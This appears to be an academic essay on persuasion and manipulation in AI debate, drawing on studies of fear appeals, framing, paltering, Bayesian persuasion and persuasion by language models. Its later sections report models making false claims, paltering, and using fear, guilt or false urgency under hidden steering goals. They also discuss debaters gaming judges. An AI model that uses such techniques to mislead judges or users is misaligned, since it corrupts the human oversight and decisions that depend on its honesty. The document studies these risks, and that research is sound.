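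Fear appeals worked better when they included a statement that people could do something effective about the threat, and when they depicted the threat as severe and likely to affect the audience. They also worked better when they recommended doing something once rather than repeatedly, and when more of the audience were women. Appeals with no statement about efficacy were weaker, as the model predicts, but didn't backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues also didn't find that very frightening messages did worse than moderately frightening ones.

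Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, looked more closely at efficacy using 158 comparisons, many of them from the same studies, with 19,736 participants. They found an average effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect was 0.35 when the message said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when it didn't mention this. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference (0.29 with the information, 0.31 without it). Seventeen comparisons used messages that cast doubt on the remedy, which should be the most likely to produce denial, but their average effect was still positive, at 0.23.

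This is mildly encouraging for AI debate. A good argument for an action needs the premise that the action works, and fear appeals were more persuasive when they included it. But they still had some effect without it. These studies measured only whether people moved towards what the message recommended, not whether the fear was proportionate. A debater could use the same techniques to exaggerate a small danger.

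There are other reasons not to rely too much on the averages. Researchers measured fear itself in only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues used, so the results are about frightening messages and don't establish that fear did the persuading. About 80% of the messages in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis concerned health. The average effect was 0.55 for cancer, but it was much smaller for the topics closer to an unsafe dam: 0.16 for safety (from three comparisons) and 0.06 for the environment. Most people in the health studies were also thinking about their own risks, while the official is deciding for others.

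Whether fear appeals change what people do is still in dispute. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Gerjo Kok and colleagues concluded in 2018 that such appeals work only in very rare cases, and their conclusion drew many replies. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw the frightening version of a flipchart were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine. These findings are less reassuring for AI debate than for public health, because a debater needs only a verdict, which is closer to an attitude than to an action like getting vaccinated.

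### Exploiting a particular judge

Emotional exploitation means winning over a judge by using a vulnerability of that particular judge. Suppose the official's younger brother drowned, and a debater who knows this dwells on drowned children. Anyone who understood what a flood would do to the valley would feel some fear and pity, and the debater may appeal to those feelings when the question is whether to move people. But the official's grief for the brother doesn't come from any fact about the valley, and another equally well-informed judge wouldn't share it.

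Rudinow's definition of manipulation covers playing on any supposed weakness, including ones nearly everyone has. For example, people often feel more for one person they can picture than for thousands they know only as a number. A debater who describes a single family may be taking advantage of this tendency, but the official shares it with most people. It is better to apply the proportion test and ask whether the family's story gives a fair idea of what would happen to everyone else.

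An accurate account of a flood may frighten an official who once survived one more than it would frighten most people, but that official may also understand it better. The debater exploits the official if it chooses its words because of this vulnerability, but not if it gives the account it would give anyone. When the debater is a model, developers can check by running the debate again without the information about the judge. If the speech no longer mentions the drowned children, the debater probably included them because of that information. The experiment by Carro and colleagues gives some reason to expect this kind of tailoring, since the models often changed sides when a prompt described the judge's outlook.

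Exploitation can pass all three tests. Suppose the official is complacent about a real danger, and a reminder of the brother makes them about as afraid as they should be. They consider the flood properly for the first time, vote to move the residents, and still agree with the decision a week later. If only the verdict matters, the reminder is hard to fault. People who think manipulation is wrong because it treats a person as a thing to operate will still object. They have a good case here, because the debater could have tried describing the flood accurately first.

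### Whether a judge should feel nothing

Someone who agrees with Aristotle about the carpenter's rule might want to keep emotion out of the debate altogether, so that the official reads only the probability of failure and an estimate of the damage. This is roughly right for the factual question, where fear can only make the official pay attention.

The practical question is harder because unemotional wording can give a false idea of how much is at stake. "A 1% seasonal probability of failure with significant downstream consequences" is accurate, but it could also describe something as minor as a flooded car park. Deigh argues that if circumstances really are alarming, describing them without feeling conveys "false ideas about the nature of the circumstances". He compares emotions to the senses, since both give us material to reason from and both sometimes mislead. He also points out that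 statistics are easy to misunderstand, yet nobody concludes that all statistical arguments are fallacious.

People tend to feel more for one person than for thousands, which supports Deigh. If the official is less moved by a figure of 1,000 deaths than they would be by one death, they feel too little concern, and describing some of the people affected may correct this. Aristotle's comparison of emotional appeals to warping a ruler assumes that the listener's judgment was sound before the appeal.

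Tannenbaum and colleagues give a similar example from a breast cancer campaign. One version of the message said that one woman in fourteen would develop the disease. Another version added: "You also run that risk!" This adds almost no information, since a woman who reads the statistic can work out that it includes her. Yet messages that stress personal risk in this way tend to be more persuasive. If two groups of women know the same facts but differ in how seriously they take them, at least one group is probably misjudging the risk. That could be the group that read the exclamation or, just as easily, the group that read only the statistic and assumed it was about other people. We can't tell which from the fear-appeal studies, because they didn't measure how much concern the facts warranted.

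So the official has no neutral wording to use. They can ask for the probability of a flood, the number of people at risk, and an accurate account of what would happen to those people. They should ask for the same about the evacuation, because debaters who describe the flood vividly but mention the evacuation only as "relocation costs" could mislead them just as badly.

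## Framing and the selection of true facts

A debater who mentions an evacuation only as "relocation costs" hasn't said anything false. People often call this framing, but they use the word for at least three things: choosing between logically equivalent wordings, such as a survival rate and a death rate; giving some considerations more space than others; and leaving a fact out altogether. Listeners can undo a change of wording with arithmetic, and they may notice lopsided emphasis, but they can't work out a missing fact from what the speaker said.

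### Equivalent wording

The best-known evidence on wording comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

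| Wording | Certain outcome | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do: 78% |

The two rows describe the same pair of programmes. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have changed their choice when the wording changed, since 72% + 78% exceeds 100% by 50 points. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

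They explain this by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. Each further life saved or lost seems to matter a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, and 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths.

The disease problem doesn't reveal which answer is right, only that the facts can't support both. It is also open to the objection that "200 people will be saved" doesn't quite say what happens to the other 400. Another problem in the same paper avoids both difficulties. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions to make together:

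- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens, yet only 3% chose it. When the researchers showed the combined options to another 86 people, all of them picked the better pair. So framing can lead people to a plainly worse choice, and restating the options can sometimes correct it completely.

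A similar restatement would fix "99 chances in 100 that it holds". A debater could say that the dam has 198 chances in 200 of holding and needs 199 to stay within the threshold. This keeps the more comfortable wording and still gives the official everything needed to answer. Leaving out the conversion is a mild case, since every listener has the information to do it, but the bare phrase seems to contribute only reassurance.

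### Emphasis

Emphasis is harder to study in this way. A speaker who stresses a different consideration usually gives the listener something different to think about, so a listener who changes their mind may be responding reasonably. Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is an accurate nutrition label, which might lead shoppers to choose food by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste. Few people would object, because health is a real reason to prefer one food to another.

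A less innocent example comes from an unpublished study by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, which Tversky and Kahneman report. People considered a hypothetical vaccine that would cut their chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. They found it less attractive when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was described as fully effective against one of two equally common strains. The two descriptions aren't equivalent, since only the second mentions strains, but the overall protection is the same. The second description emphasizes that the protection against one strain is complete.

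A debater could do this with a repair to the dam. Suppose half the risk comes from water seeping under the foundations, and a repair would stop the seepage. "The repair eliminates the danger from seepage" is true and sounds much better than "the repair lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200". But the official needs the second sentence to compare the repaired dam's risk with the threshold.

The fair comparison with an earlier dam failure is also a kind of emphasis, because the debater has picked one dam out of many. The comparison has so far looked harmless under almost every definition and rule, and the debater does explain how the two dams differ. But the official can learn very little from one failure about how likely failure is. If 100 dams share the fault and records cover ten winters, a 1 in 100 chance of each dam failing in a winter should produce about ten recorded failures, and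 a 1 in 1,000 chance should produce about one. The debater will probably find a failure to describe in either case, so the official would learn much more from the number of failures.

The comparison is therefore a good argument about how a dam like this fails, what the warning signs are, and how much time residents would have. If a debater uses it to argue that failure is likely, they should also give the number of similar dams that held. A debater who omits that number hasn't necessarily manipulated anyone, but the official should treat the example only as an illustration.

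### Omission and paltering

Nobody can say everything they know, and courts generally let an advocate leave damaging facts for the other side to raise. How much an omission harms a listener depends on whether they know to ask about it. In a 1999 negotiation exercise by Maurice Schweitzer and Rachel Croson, people sold a computer with a faulty hard drive. Buyers who didn't ask direct questions never heard about the fault. Sellers were far more likely to admit it when asked, although some lied.

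A third possibility lies between keeping quiet and lying. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, define paltering as the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Their example is a company whose sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year:

- The seller lies by saying "I expect sales to grow next year."
- The seller palters by replying to a question about next year with "Well, as you know, over the last 10 years our sales have grown consistently."
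- The seller misleads by omission if the buyer says that sales will surely keep growing and the seller doesn't correct this.

People seem to find paltering easier to live with than lying. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, compared with 57% who said they misled by omission and 21% who said they lied. About a third thought of their paltering as honest, while only 5% thought this of their lies. There is reason to be careful with this survey because one co-author, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her co-authors state on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she helped collect the survey data, but not the data for the paper's other studies.

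One of those other studies supports the same conclusion. Rogers and colleagues asked 550 people to imagine selling a car that had twice failed to start in the past year. A buyer asks whether it has ever had problems. Everyone could tell the truth, which gave them a 30% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus. About half could instead lie and say the car had never had problems, for an 80% chance. The others could palter by saying that it drove smoothly and had started at −5 degrees Fahrenheit the week before, for a 60% chance. More people misled the buyer when the option was paltering (71%) than when it was lying (55%), even though paltering was less likely to earn the bonus. Participants also rated paltering as much more ethical, at 4.05 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.12 for lying.

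In later experiments, however, Rogers and colleagues found that targets who discovered the deception judged paltering about as harshly as lying, and judged it more harshly when it was a reply to a direct question.

An AI debater may have no self-image to protect, but rewarding it for winning could still lead it to prefer misleading true statements to false ones, if opponents and judges catch the false ones more easily. In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2007) consider this practice, which they call paltering, hard to detect and troubling to punish, and therefore hard to deter. They conclude that when harmful paltering is proven, the penalty should be at least as severe as for a lie.

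If a debater doesn't mention the dam's inspection report, and the opponent has a copy, the omission is ordinary advocacy. But suppose the official asks whether inspectors have found anything wrong, and the debater replies, "Engineers visit every year, and the dam has held for sixty winters." Both statements are true, but the reply is deceptive because it invites the official to conclude that the engineers found nothing wrong. It would be just as deceptive if the debater had volunteered it. An omission becomes deceptive when the debater uses it to support a conclusion that the report would undermine.

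### Does it matter that framing is unavoidable?

Debaters have to choose some wording, and in a 200-word turn they have to leave out most of what they know. Some defenders of nudges (subtle changes to how choices are presented, meant to improve people's decisions) argue that deliberate framing isn't manipulative because some framing is unavoidable. A surgeon, for example, has to choose whether to give the survival rate, the death rate, or both, and if both, which to give first.

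Noggle replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a story about a crowded subway train. Jones is on his way to a job interview, and the car is so full that he can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Somebody was going to jostle the rival anyway, but that doesn't excuse Jones.

This reply to the argument works, because even if some influence of a certain kind is bound to happen, it doesn't follow that any particular use of it is acceptable. But the surgeon's position isn't quite like Jones's. Jones could have stood still and left the jostling to the crowd, whereas a surgeon who knows how the two rates affect patients will push the patient in a foreseeable direction by choosing either one. Tossing a coin would make the direction random, but it's odd to think that this shows a patient more respect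 than a careful explanation does. So the surgeon can't be at fault merely for choosing knowingly, and any fault has to depend on the purpose of the choice. Picking the words most likely to get a signature is quite like shoving a rival off a train, but that comparison doesn't fit a surgeon who picks the words that will give this patient the most accurate idea of the operation.

It may be impossible to tell why a trained debater chooses its words. But one can usually check whether it could have informed the judge better in the same space, and often it could have, which weakens the excuse that framing and selection are unavoidable. "It has 198 chances in 200 of holding, and the threshold is 199" is hardly longer than the misleading version. A debater with 200 words has room to mention the bad inspection, even though it can't list every inspection since the dam opened.

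### The prosecutor's test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selecting true facts works even on a judge who makes no reasoning mistakes.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the prosecutor and the judge both know this. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and minds both kinds of error equally, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent and is assumed to convict.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation, such as which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows what he chose and why.

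With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the guilty 30%. The prosecutor can do better with a test that always incriminates a guilty defendant and sometimes incriminates an innocent one. Call the chance of the latter *q*. By Bayes's rule, the probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*).

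The judge convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7*q* to be no more than 0.3, so the highest *q* the prosecutor can use is 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Test incriminates | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The test incriminates 60 in every 100 defendants, and the judge convicts them all, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible.

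The judge isn't making a mistake, because the chance of guilt really is 0.5 each time the test incriminates someone. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 0.3 she started with, and they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. A perfect test would make her certain of guilt in 30 cases out of 100, which is more certainty than she needs to convict. The prosecutor's test raises her belief only to the 0.5 she needs, so it can incriminate another 30 defendants, all innocent. In the other 40 cases she becomes sure of innocence, but this doesn't hurt the prosecutor because she would have acquitted those defendants without a test.

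If the judge acquits everybody, she is right about 70 defendants in 100. With the prosecutor's test, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, which is also 70. The test gives her real evidence but doesn't increase the number of verdicts she gets right.

### Is the prosecutor manipulating the judge?

Kamenica and Gentzkow write of a sender "manipulating her action", but economists use the word loosely. On most of the philosophers' definitions, the prosecutor isn't a manipulator. His influence isn't hidden, because the judge knows the design of the test and the motive behind it. He doesn't pressure her or play on her feelings. He also doesn't trick her, at least in Noggle's sense, since a belief of 0.5 is exactly what the evidence supports.

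Under the definitions based on reasons, it is less clear whether the prosecutor manipulates the judge. She reasons perfectly in Gorin's narrow sense, which takes her information as given, but falls short in the broad sense, because a better test would have given her reasons to acquit 30 innocent people. Whether the prosecutor made her deliberation worse depends on the comparison. She does no worse than she would have with no investigation, but much worse than with a perfect one. If she was entitled to the best test available, he interfered with her efforts to respond to the reasons there are; otherwise he only failed to help. The prosecutor's conduct is most clearly manipulation on Klenk's account, because he would have picked a test that revealed even less if it had produced more convictions.

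For the case as described, "no" seems the better answer. But half of the people the judge convicts are innocent, which is a serious failure that a rule against manipulation wouldn't prevent. It happens because a party with an interest in the verdict controls which evidence is created.

The answer changes if the judge doesn't know how the test works. Suppose she assumes it is an ordinary, reliable test and puts the probability of guilt at 0.9. A prosecutor who tells her only that the test incriminated the defendant is then paltering. An official judging a debate is probably more like her than like a judge who knows how the test works. The debater may have considered a dozen ways to measure the dam's safety and reported the one that suited its side, and the debate may not reveal that there were others.

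Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor reports every result. They defend this partly by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. They also prove that the outcome is the same if he can withhold results, as long as the judge knows which test he ran and can verify whatever he reports. No other way of communicating would do better for him against a rational judge, so with these starting figures he can win at most 60% of the time. A debater who won more often than that over many such cases would have to be exploiting the judge's errors.

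### When an opponent forces disclosure

The defendant might also have a lawyer who can order tests. After the prosecutor's test incriminates someone, the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is exactly 0.5, so the slightest evidence of innocence will lead her to acquit. The defence lawyer could order a second test that proves guilt about 2% of the time and otherwise lowers her belief to 0.49. The 60 convictions would then fall to about one.

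The prosecutor's best protection is to order the perfect test, because no later evidence can change the mind of a judge who is already certain. The defence lawyer can do the same, so each can guarantee the result of full disclosure, 30 convictions and 70 acquittals. Since one lawyer can gain only what the other loses, neither can do better, and the prosecutor loses the extra 30 convictions.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica 2011, final version 2017) shows that fully opposed senders reveal everything under certain conditions, though in other settings competition can leave the decision-maker worse off. One condition is that the senders' payoffs aren't simply proportional to the judge's belief. AI debate doesn't meet this condition if a debater's reward is just the probability the judge gives to its answer. If a rational judge starts with a probability of 0.3, the average stays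 at 0.3 whatever tests anyone runs, so neither debater gains anything on average by revealing more. The eight-vote scheme that Kenton and colleagues used would create this situation if the share of votes matched the judge's belief. A reward for winning outright would not, because then it matters which side of 0.5 the judge ends up on.

The argument also holds only if both debaters have access to the same evidence. If the debater arguing that the residents should stay has the only copy of the inspection report, the opponent can't produce it.

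The official might still get the report disclosed by being suspicious. Suppose inspectors give every dam a grade from A to E, and debaters can withhold a grade but can't fake one. A debater who wants the residents to stay would show an A. An official who hears no grade can infer that it is B or lower, so a debater with a B would do better to show it. The same reasoning applies to a C and then a D, until silence can only mean an E. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition may be unnecessary when the person deciding is this sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want.

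An official who has never heard of the grades can't reason like this. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition isn't generally sufficient for such people either, but it can make up for what they don't know when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In AI debate with a constant-sum reward, one debater's gain is the other's loss, so on this point debate is in a better position than most lobbying or advertising.

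Limited space can lead debaters to omit important facts. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when senders must give something up to disclose verifiable information, each may reveal less than it would alone, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. Each sender expects further evidence to bring the receiver closer to the sender's own view, so each has less reason to disclose evidence if the other will. Debaters with 200 words a turn give up whatever else they could have said in that space. Both might leave out a dull but important survey in favour of something livelier.

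Debaters who speak in turn may also reveal less than the theory predicts. Wu (2021), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that when two senders have constant-sum payoffs, there is always an equilibrium that reveals the truth. There is also a "silent" equilibrium, in which at most one sender contributes real information. Silence from the second speaker is therefore hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the first has already revealed everything. When Wu and Ye (2023), in *Competition in persuasion*, tested the theory on people, single senders mostly chose a noisy test and receivers went along with it, much as in the prosecutor example. Adding a competing sender increased the information revealed, but still left it well below full disclosure.

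Unlike Tversky and Kahneman's students, the prosecutor's judge is unaffected by wording. She treats "99 chances in 100 that it holds" and "1 chance in 100 that it fails" as the same evidence and would never vote differently on the two, but a real official might. An opponent can therefore get the inspection report into the debate and still lose the vote because of how each side words its findings.

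## How language models change people's minds

Most of what researchers know about persuasion by language models comes from experiments in which one model argues for one side without an opponent, much as in consultancy. The results can't establish how a debate would go, but they do show which methods change people's minds, and so whether rewarding persuasion is likely to encourage evidence, false claims, or emotional and social pressure.

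In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, apparently because the model gave them information. Later experiments have mostly confirmed that models persuade people by giving them information, but they also suggest that the information doesn't have to be true.

### How large the effects are

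Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In each conversation, one of 19 models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

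Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether conversations with a language model could change voters' minds during election campaigns. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that more than 2,300 people in the American experiment exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Opinions of presidential candidates were harder to shift than opinions about policy. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits on a 100-point scale.

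*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 with human persuaders. In the experiment, 900 people argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion with quiz questions that had right answers. Quiz takers earned money for accuracy while chatting with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for steering them. On about half the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

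Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the models against stronger opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Experiment | Compared with | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
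| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 11.8 points for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o | 36% to 42% after a month, for an earlier GPT-4o |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Views before the conversation | 2 to 3 points | About a third after a month |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human opponents without personal details | 81% higher odds of agreeing more with GPT-4 when it had the details; no clear difference when it didn't | Not measured |
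| Liu and colleagues | Paid human persuaders | Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, against 59.9% for people | Not measured |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Elite debaters, who moved people 8.3 points | Models moved people 4.6 points further | After 5 to 10 months, models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of all human persuaders from 7.3 to nothing detectable |

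*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people (a gap of 0.02 standard deviations). The result depended heavily on the model, the subject and the design of the conversation. The 2026 experiment used newer models in fairly long conversations, so the two findings are compatible.

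### The number of claims

In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger models were more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. The training a model received afterwards mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's view, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

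The models also got different instructions about how to argue. Telling them to provide facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than that simple instruction: recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing (a method that relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories). Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Lin and colleagues found much the same when they analysed 27 strategies in conversations from their own research. According to Vargiu and Nai, supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success, and emotional appeals were rarer and less persuasive.

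These are correlations, and a model that makes more claims may differ in other ways. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to testing the cause in 2026. Their human debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Shorter, slower messages also give people more time to think of objections, so the restriction changed more than the number of claims. But people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell about twice as far as their ratings of how enjoyable or understanding their partner was.

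Telling models to avoid facts gives less consistent results. In Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment, a model arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 percentage points, but by only 2.5 points when it was told to avoid facts and evidence. Avoiding facts made no reliable difference to vote choice when the model argued for his rival Mark Carney, or in a similar experiment in Poland. So models can persuade people without many facts, though they usually seem to do better with them.

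### False claims

In the 2025 experiments, a fact-checking model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasive effect also lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model built to be as persuasive as possible would shift people's views by about 16 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

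This doesn't mean that falsehoods are especially persuasive. When the same researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. David Rand, a co-author, told Science News that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A more likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce more and more facts runs short of good ones.

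In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, so false claims don't seem to be any less persuasive. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (*r* = 0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People who heard more false claims were just as likely to feel they had learned a lot.

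Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested more directly whether truth makes arguments more persuasive. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards, which was free to lie, raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it, and the difference between the two wasn't significant. People rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger and more informative. But the arguments against them moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for the arguments in favor.

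The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results until the researchers told it to use only accurate arguments. It then lowered belief in the conspiracy by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but raised it by only 4.6. The increase was smaller partly because, in roughly one conversation in seven, the model didn't argue for the conspiracy and often argued against it instead. Even when it did argue for the conspiracy, it had only 64% of its earlier effect. This is some of the best evidence that the better side of a question has an advantage in persuasion, though the advantage appeared only when the model was told to use only accurate arguments on both sides.

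The truthful model could still mislead people. In the quarter of its conversations where its claims were most accurate, belief in the conspiracy rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, because the model stressed suggestive facts and left out the context that would have explained them.

The quiz experiment is more reassuring. People gave the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, but there was less room to improve on right ones. Unlike the official above the dam, the quiz takers presumably already knew something about many of the questions, which helped them resist.

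### Evidence that a reader can't check

Persuading people with facts can be closer to manipulation than it looks. Someone who changes their mind after reading 30 relevant facts may be responding to reasons. But if false claims would have persuaded them just as well, their belief depends much more on whether the message looks like evidence than on whether it is evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more people, which their data can't separate:

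- Each claim adds a little to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to this particular person.
- People treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong.

The first two could describe good reasoning, if the claims are relevant and the person has reason to trust them. The third is a rule of thumb that works fairly well with human speakers, who usually have to know a subject to make 30 claims about it. It fails when producing another claim takes no effort.

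Suppose a debater makes 37 claims about the dam to the official, and seven of them are false. Checking even three at random would give the official about a 48% chance of finding at least one false claim. But the official can't check most of the claims, because that would take an engineer, the original records, or a week.

The 30 true claims are a problem too, because a model trained on everything written about the dam could perhaps find 30 true points for moving the residents and another 30 for leaving them where they are. If it could do this whether or not the dam was sound, the official can't judge the risk from the length of either list. The official needs to check whether any of the points would be surprising if the dam were safe, and a long list makes those points harder to find.

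One could object that people have to take most facts on trust, and that it isn't irrational to believe a source that is right four times out of five. I think this objection mostly holds for a single claim. It is weaker for the whole message, because trust should fall when a source becomes less accurate, and in these experiments it barely did. Trust should also depend on what the source leaves out.

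Whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. It fits the hidden-influence account if readers don't realise that the number of claims is affecting them, and it fits Klenk's account if the model would have made the same claims whether or not those claims revealed reasons. It involves no pressure. Most readers would see a debater who argued this way as a careful expert.

### Emotional and social pressure

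*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies by Google DeepMind researchers with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal without the techniques and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read one-sided information cards instead.

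The researchers measured separately how often the model used the techniques (its propensity) and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour (its efficacy). They looked for eight techniques:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other people or groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

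In the policy conversations, the model used at least one of these in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when it wasn't. The two versions were about equally persuasive on policy, and both were more persuasive than the cards. The version with manipulative instructions did better on some measures in finance and health, but most comparisons between the two showed no significant difference.

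Appeals to fear and guilt actually went with less change in the direction the model wanted, while maligning others and sowing doubt about people's surroundings went with more change of belief. It would be a mistake to conclude that guilt backfires. The researchers didn't correct these correlations for the number they tested, and the model may have turned to guilt mainly when someone was already resisting. (Experiments on fear appeals do find a modest persuasive effect.)

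Pressure may matter more for what people do than for what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Their second experiment compared eight strategies, including stirring emotions, prompting people to imagine later regret, and asking for small commitments before larger ones. Conversations raised the share who signed by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. Strategies that changed attitudes more weren't reliably better at getting people to sign.

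Even so, all eight strategies worked, and the gaps between them were small. Information can also lead people to act. In the last of the 2026 experiments against human experts, Claude Opus 4.6 gave people concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children would achieve. These people donated about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence.

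This suggests that different tactics would work best for the official's two questions in the dam debate. An estimate of the risk is a belief, so a debater would probably do best by presenting many facts. Ordering 4,000 people to move is an action, so a debater might gain more by appealing to regret or securing a commitment, for example by getting the official to agree early on that lives come first.

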